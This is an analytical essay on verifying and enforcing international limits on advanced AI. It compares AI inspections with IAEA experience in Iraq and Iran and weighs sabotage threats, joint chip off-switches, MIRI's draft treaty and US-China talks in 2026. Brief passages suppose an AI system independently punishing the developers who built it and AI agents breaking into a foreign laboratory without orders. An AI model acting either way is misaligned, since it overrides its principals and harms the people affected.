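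The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped its work a second time. Its inspectors next visited a site on 1–3 June, at Bushehr, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

In mid-June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, accuses the United States of breaking the memorandum three weeks later by resuming its attacks. Iran then allowed no inspections until after the Board voted on 9 September to report it to the Security Council.

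The United States, Britain, France and Germany say in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Board repeatedly deferred this report to give Iran time to cooperate. Iran's cooperation got worse instead, but the delay was hardly a fair test of giving Iran more time, because two wars broke out during it.

### What inspectors could verify before and after

| | Just before the June 2025 strikes | Late February 2026 | November 2026 |
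|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 432.9 kg verified of an estimated 440.9 kg | Amount and location unknown | Amount and location unknown |
| Enrichment plants | Three under inspection, a fourth just declared | No access | No access |
| Undamaged facilities | Under inspection | All but one visited since the strikes | Only Bushehr visited since the second war began |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | No access | No access |
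| Undeclared places | No Additional Protocol visits since February 2021 | No visits | No visits |

The most important loss is verification of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is a short technical step from the 90 percent needed for weapons. Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency is supposed to verify such material every month but has not done so since June 2025.

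Satellite images have not made up for the lack of access. In early 2026, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium. It also saw activity at the bombed enrichment plants, but could not tell what it was for without going inside.

Grossi called the strikes "devastating" and said they had considerably delayed Iran's ability to make a weapon, but added that a country with the necessary knowledge can rebuild. The strikes gave other governments more time, but left them with less warning of any Iranian attempt to build a weapon.

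An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose a state needs six months to turn its declared uranium into a bomb, and monthly inspections would reveal a diversion within one month, leaving its rivals at least five months to respond. Suppose a strike raises the time needed to 24 months but also ends inspections. The rivals would then have more time to respond only if their spies discovered the new effort in less than 19 months.

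Israeli intelligence evidently knew a great deal about Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iraq's secret nuclear effort after the Osirak raid went largely undetected for most of a decade.

### Where access stands at the end of 2026

Iran told the UN nuclear agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was publicly threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also promised to resume full inspections once the law and actual conditions allowed. The latest inspection the agency has reported was at Bushehr on 12–15 September.

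At a Board meeting on 19 November, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They pointed out that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to entering the bombed sites and that inspectors have long been ready to return. At the Security Council in October, Grossi had himself called for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

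Najafi bases Iran's refusal on the law of treaties, which allows a state to suspend an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible to perform. He argues that Iran cannot provide safe access during a war, and that the agency admitted this when it withdrew its inspectors.

Danger to inspectors cannot fully explain why Iran keeps them away from Isfahan and Fordow, because Iran let inspectors into Bushehr in June 2026 after reporting several attacks on that site in March and April. Satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

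A better explanation is that inspections at those sites would reveal the information an attacker most wants. Iran would have to tell the agency where its uranium is to account for it, and Iran's enemies sit on the Board that receives the agency's reports. In November, Iran complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's work had to stay confidential. Iran may also be withholding access to use it in negotiations. According to the Arms Control Association, President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

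Threats have been less useful in Iran than they were in Iraq, partly because Iran has had little assurance that cooperation would end them. Iran improved access in September 2025, when it still hoped to avoid sanctions, and cancelled the Cairo agreement after sanctions returned. Similarly, Iraq gave way in 1998 while American aircraft were in the air, then shut inspectors out after the bombing. The exception is January 1993, when Iraq restored access after limited strikes. The bombing was brief, and Iraq knew what would stop it.

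### Where AI differs

No state could treat the United States or China as the Security Council treated Iraq, because both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Each side would also threaten the other, so each would probably demand inspections of the other in return.

A nuclear-armed state also has less to fear from telling inspectors where its data centres are, because it can deter attacks on them. But under MAIM, such states would have to expect sabotage in peacetime. A government that thinks a rival may disable its most advanced project would have reason to fear declaring where its chips are and what they are doing, because that information would be as useful to the rival as the location of Iran's uranium would be to Israel.

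Models are also much harder to account for than uranium. If Iran moved 40 kilograms of enriched uranium, an inspector could discover the loss by weighing what remained, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors could count chips somewhat as they count centrifuges, and after an attack they could still establish how many chips had survived, but they could never be sure that they had found every copy of the model.

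Losing inspections is also more likely to outweigh the benefit of sabotage in AI, because an attack on a data centre may delay a project by only months, while the raid on Osirak may have delayed Iraq by years. Suppose an AI project needs 12 months to reach a dangerous capability and inspectors would detect it after one, giving rivals 11 months of warning. If a strike adds six months but ends inspections, rivals get less warning than that unless their spies detect the new effort within seven months. The Board of Governors took fifteen months to report Iran to the Council, which is longer than the project in this example would take without a strike.

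Private companies build the leading American models, whereas government organisations ran the nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran. Inspectors in an AI laboratory would see trade secrets valuable to competitors, so a spying affair like UNSCOM's would turn companies as well as governments against inspections. A company might also hide work from its own government, which could then unknowingly give inspectors a false declaration. But companies have many employees who can resign and talk, and investors and customers who demand information. Iraq's secret programme had no such investors or customers, and the most important revelations about it came from a man who had to flee the country first.

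## How a verification agency and sabotage threats could work together

No agreement set out when Israel or the United States could attack nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, so inspectors had to cope with whatever those governments decided. States that wanted to use both inspectors and threats of sabotage for AI could agree beforehand on the steps leading to sabotage. They could do this in at least four ways.

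| Step | Threats as a stopgap | Agency reports, states decide | Treaty allows force after a finding | Joint off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Spies and satellites | Inspectors, with tips from spies | Inspectors, with tips from spies | Inspectors or monitoring devices on the chips |
| Notice | A warning from the rival | The agency's report | A formal complaint, then the report | An alert to everyone who holds a key |
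| Time to comply | Whatever the rival allows | Whatever each rival allows | A fixed period | A fixed period, possibly very short |
| Decision | Each rival's leaders | Each rival's leaders | A council's vote | The key holders |
| Response | Sabotage | Anything from sanctions to sabotage | Only what the council approves | The chips stop working |
| Where it breaks | States keep their means of sabotage after inspections begin | Governments draw different conclusions from the same facts | The vote comes too late or fails | Thieves steal a key, or some chips have no switch |

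### Threats until inspections exist

Hendrycks and colleagues favour treating the standoff as a stopgap, writing that it is "not meant to persist for decades". They expect states to add joint measures to the ones they take alone, supplementing espionage with verification and sabotage with joint off-switches.

The proposed model for mutual observation is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. For AI, the purpose would be to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services, so that a rival would not attack the harmless ones by mistake. But flying over a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. The treaty also lost its two most important members when the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

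Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also suggest inspections by AI, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI system would examine a project's code and commands on site, then report only whether the developer was building a new destabilising model. A human inspector who read the same code might remember or leak trade secrets. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information, so even 20 inspections a year would reveal almost nothing else.

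Both governments would have to trust the same system, though. If the United States supplied it, China might suspect that it copied secrets or gave false verdicts. The two governments could build it together and test it on practice cases, but it could still inspect only the code the host showed it. A host could present a harmless program and run a different one, so somebody would have to check what the chips were running. A verdict without reasoning is also poor evidence in a dispute, because the accused government can reject it and other countries can't check how it was reached.

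### The circularity objection

A verification agency also needs access for its inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. In MIRI's critique, Abecassis objects that this argument is circular, because a state would need inspections to see a rival's AI research well enough to make the threat credible.

Abecassis suggests threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI until the rival admits inspectors, but calls this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. Any openness obtained this way would also need very careful checking.

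A better reply is to change what triggers the threat. The objection is strong if the trigger is an intelligence recursion, which happens out of sight, but much weaker if the trigger is a refusal to let inspectors into a large data centre. Satellites can detect the building, and everyone can see whether the inspectors got in. Threats against Iraq worked best when they concerned something equally visible, such as permission for a flight. Credibility remains a problem, since few governments would believe that a rival would risk nuclear war over a refused inspection.

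Inspections might also begin without coercion. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that states can reduce the risk of sabotage by being more open. Suppose a government thinks its harmless data centre has a 10 percent chance of being attacked by mistake, and that it would lose 100 in such an attack. Admitting inspectors would expose secrets worth 6 but lower that chance to 2 percent. Its expected loss, including the exposed secrets, would fall from 10 to 8, so it should admit them. As more harmless sites opened, the closed ones would look more suspicious, pressing their owners to open them too.

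This works only if inspections do not make an attack much more damaging. If inspectors' data helped a rival aim so well that an attack would cause a loss of 300, the expected loss from opening the site would be 12, and the government would keep it closed. Neither reply helps with a secret site that nobody has noticed.

Sabotage threats used as a stopgap are most likely to fail when inspections begin. Each state should then give up sabotage, but no inspector can confirm that a rival has removed all the malware it planted years earlier. The state that is better at sabotage also gives up more. States could give up sabotage one site at a time, each promising not to sabotage a data centre once inspectors are working there.

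### An undeclared training run

A hypothetical case shows how the second and third arrangements differ. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (the calculations that chips perform). An American company secretly starts a 100-day run on 20,000 Nvidia H100s, which are AI chips from 2022. At half their rated speed, the chips perform about 8.5 × 10²³ operations a day. The run exceeds the limit on its second day and would finish at about 85 times the limit. On day 30, Chinese intelligence notices how much electricity the site is using.

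**If the agency only reports facts**, China passes its tip to the inspectors, who request access. They enter on day 36 and take their own measurements. On day 40 they tell all members that 20,000 chips have been training a large undeclared model. China can cite evidence that did not come from its own spies, and other governments can use the same evidence to judge its reaction.

The agency would have no role after reporting its findings. China's leaders might then impose sanctions, set a deadline, or secretly corrupt the training run the next day, before the United States had a chance to comply. The US government might accept every measurement and still deny that the run was dangerous, and nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute. If the US government refused the agency access, it could report only the refusal. China would then have to rely on its original intelligence, and when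 violations are rare, most such unconfirmed alarms are false.

This arrangement gives inspectors some protection from political pressure, because they can publish the number of chips, the power use and the dates without having to declare a violation that might start a war.

**If the treaty requires a finding first**, China files a complaint on day 30. Suppose a council of fifteen states decides by majority, without vetoes. The United States has five days to explain. The council takes three days to order an inspection, and the inspectors get access a day later and work for three days. The council votes on day 45 and gives the United States ten days to stop the run. If the run has not stopped by day 55, other parties may carry out the response the council has approved.

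By then the chips have performed about 47 times the permitted number of operations. Sabotage would prevent the remaining 45 days of training, but the company would already have a powerful model and could have copied it. A serious order to comply would therefore have to cover every copy of the weights as well as the chips.

The procedure takes 25 days. If China had noticed the run on day 80, training would have finished before the deadline. One remedy is to require the accused state to pause the run as soon as a complaint arrives. MIRI's draft treaty puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 20,000 would cost about $625 million. If the chips last four years, an innocent company that paused for the 15 days between complaint and vote would lose about $6 million worth of their use. That is a small price for avoiding a mistaken attack, although the company would also lose time to its competitors.

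Rivals could abuse such a rule. Twenty complaints a year against the same site, each triggering a 15-day pause, would keep it idle for 300 days. The treaty would need to limit the number of complaints against each site and perhaps penalize baseless ones.

The vote is the bigger problem, because the United States and China are unlikely to join a council that could outvote them. Giving each a veto would let either one block action, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can.

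### What MIRI's draft allows against violators

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the United States and China vetoes but does not require a finding before the use of force. The two countries would at first be the only members of its governing Executive Council. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections.

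The draft draws most of its red lines in numbers:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are forbidden.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At half speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Under Article II, parties assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. A rival can therefore count computing operations instead of guessing at intentions, which makes MAIM's red line much less vague.

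But Article VIII also restricts research, including work on training methods that need much less computing power. A few people with ordinary computers could break that rule, and foreign intelligence agencies would find them far harder to identify than a data centre. The head of the technical body can also tighten the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, so a training run could become illegal after it had started.

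Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that any state or other actor is breaking the main limits, or is about to, in order to develop superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. The party should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it can skip these steps in an emergency.

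The attacker also has obligations. Its attack must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, though it can delay publication for security reasons. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these requirements.

A state may raise a concern under Article XI before it acts. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then orders an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. According to the draft's commentary, the hope is that these deadlines are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they attack, but no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

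In the example of the American training run, the United States could veto the inspection. China could then attack based on its own evidence. The Council reviews every Protective Action afterwards, but China could block a ruling against itself. The draft therefore still relies on threats for enforcement between the two strongest parties, though it adds a clearer red line and a duty to explain. It is much stricter towards other countries, because none of them would initially have a veto over inspections or rulings.

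The promise not to retaliate is also weak when it matters most, because it covers only justified attacks, and a government whose data centre has just been blown up will rarely agree that the attack was justified. Article XII describes such attacks as self-defence, but the UN Charter offers little support for that claim.

A state can leave with twelve months' notice. During that time it must remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. A state that left in order to race would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and could argue that its consent to being attacked had ended with its membership.

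### Joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues do not describe how joint off-switches would work. MIRI's draft agreement mentions two possibilities in its commentary but not in the treaty text. The United States and China could install killswitches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Alternatively, manufacturers could build new chips that need continuing approval from several parties.

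A chip of the second kind might need a new digital licence every 30 days. If inspectors reported a violation, the parties would warn the host and refuse to renew the licences unless the host stopped the run. The chips would stop when the old licences expired, without an explosion or a cyberattack, and the parties could restart them later. A permanent killswitch would act faster, but it could not be reversed if it were used by mistake.

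The voting rule matters as much as the engineering. Suppose five countries share control and err independently. Each has a 10 percent chance of voting to stop a harmless project and an 80 percent chance of voting to stop a real violation.

| Votes needed to stop the chips | Harmless project stopped | Real violation stopped | Real violation stopped if the violator has one of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
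| Any one of five | 41% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% | 82% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% | 0% |

The first rule, like MAIM, tends to punish harmless projects. Requiring all five votes gives the violator a veto. A majority rule avoids most of both problems, although its success rate falls to 51 percent if the violator has an ally who always votes with it. Mistaken majorities would also be more common than in the table if voters relied on the same bad intelligence.

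The United States and China would have to accept that other countries could switch off much of their AI industry. They might fear that someone would use the switch in a trade dispute or at the start of a war, and their armed forces would probably refuse to depend on chips that could be switched off this way. Inspectors would still need to find existing chips, which have no such switch, and check that nobody had disabled the switches on new ones.

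### Penalties short of sabotage

States could also punish violations through trade. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. The paper is about reaching a deal, but a state might use similar pressure to enforce one.

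AI chips would be an obvious thing to withhold. Suppose China has 100 units of computing power and would import another 50 evenly over the next year. If the United States and its allies cut off the supply, China would average 100 units that year instead of 125. In Cotra's model of AI research, this 20 percent reduction would slow research directed by people by about 11 percent if labour were unchanged, and fully automated research by 20 percent. China could reduce the effect by making more chips itself.

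Cutting off chip imports would not stop a training run on chips the company already had. It would be more useful against repeated cheating over several years, as the lost imports would add up. It also has practical advantages over sabotage, since governments can impose it gradually, reverse it and usually defend it in law, and they do not need to know the layout of a data centre.

However, a government cannot threaten to withhold what it already withholds. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Each restriction leaves the United States with less to threaten later, although it could offer to lift the restriction in exchange for an agreement.

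*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a penalty that no state would have to carry out. Governments, companies and the public would declare that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gain from breaking it. A future superintelligence would learn of this norm, perhaps from its training data. If it shared human ideas of fairness, it might punish the cheats who built it, or refuse to reward them.

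Suppose the cheats value success at 100 and the punishment at -150. Cheating stops being worthwhile if they think their own AI system is more than two-thirds likely to punish them. The people most likely to cheat are those who expect their system to obey them, and they will think punishment much less likely than that. Manheim answers that an AI system that disregards such agreements would be untrustworthy, so building it would be disastrous for its makers too. That should worry cautious developers, though reckless ones have probably already dismissed the danger.

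Manheim claims only that the declaration would shift incentives at least slightly. It would require little and would work even if inspectors never detected the cheating. But the punishment would come after somebody had built a superintelligence, which the other penalties are meant to prevent.

### Protecting the sites that inspectors visit

A government that admits inspectors needs some assurance that it is not helping its rivals choose targets. The parties could promise not to attack any data centre under inspection. India and Pakistan, two hostile states with nuclear weapons, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. However, neither country inspects the other's sites or can check that the list it receives is complete.

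Rivals could promise not to attack a declared data centre as long as its host gave inspectors full access and obeyed any order to stop a run. If the host refused, the promise would end after a fixed period, which would give inspectors and staff time to leave. Declaring a data centre would then make it safer, whereas Iran seems to fear that revealing where its uranium is would make an attack easier. But a host might hide a forbidden run inside a protected building, and a rival that doubted the inspectors' ability to find it might break its promise.

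Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement contains no exception for monitored sites. The draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. In a challenge inspection, the inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but both governments would receive ordinary monitoring data and other countries' declarations in full.

This rule makes sense because neither country would trust a summary that the other might have influenced. But the countries do not need equally detailed information about everything. To check a training run, an analyst needs the number of chips, their workload and the total power use. A saboteur would also want the layout of the cooling system, the position of the backup generators and the names of the engineers. If inspectors needed these details at all, they could examine them on site and leave the records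 there. There is little point in hiding the building's location, since a rival with satellites could probably find it.

The draft's rules on espionage create another problem because they could protect hacking. Each party promises not to interfere with the others' "National Technical Means", a term from Cold War treaties that mostly meant satellites. The draft's definition includes cyber capabilities if states use them for verification and within international law. If a company blocked a rival state's hackers, that state might therefore accuse it of obstructing verification. The parties would need to specify which systems foreign services could enter, or exclude hacking from the promise.

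Owners would accept limits on hardening more readily if inspected sites were protected from sabotage, since leaving them exposed would be less risky. Inspectors could check how deep a building is, how many large sites a country has and whether it has installed missile defences. They would have more trouble checking limits on computer security, because measuring it would mean looking for weaknesses that a saboteur could use.

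The draft already limits dispersal by requiring states to bring large groups of chips together in monitored facilities. That makes the chips easier for inspectors to count, but it also gives an attacker fewer sites to hit. A state would be taking a serious risk if it gathered its chips before its rivals had promised not to attack them.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to inspections or penalties for AI projects, but they have begun to set up ways to talk. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese government's statement had nearly the same wording but called the subject AI. This difference matters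 less than it might seem, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so an "SI incident" need not involve superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, with the next talks due that month, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert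 Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition, BigGo Finance reported. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). If both countries kept to this agreement, it would rule out automatic retaliation for sabotage, but a president could still order an attack.

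The incident channel would be most useful after an accident. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, the US government could quickly say that nobody had ordered it and offer evidence before China decided how to respond. In September the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Commanders could use these to explain that an attack on a power plant was not the start of a wider war, though the explanation would help only if the other side believed it.

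The channel would be less useful for detecting the undeclared training run. Bessent described a way for a country to report problems with its own models, and a government hiding a run would not report it. China could still use the channel to ask about the site's electricity use, but neither government has announced a deadline for answering or a right to send inspectors if the answer is unconvincing.
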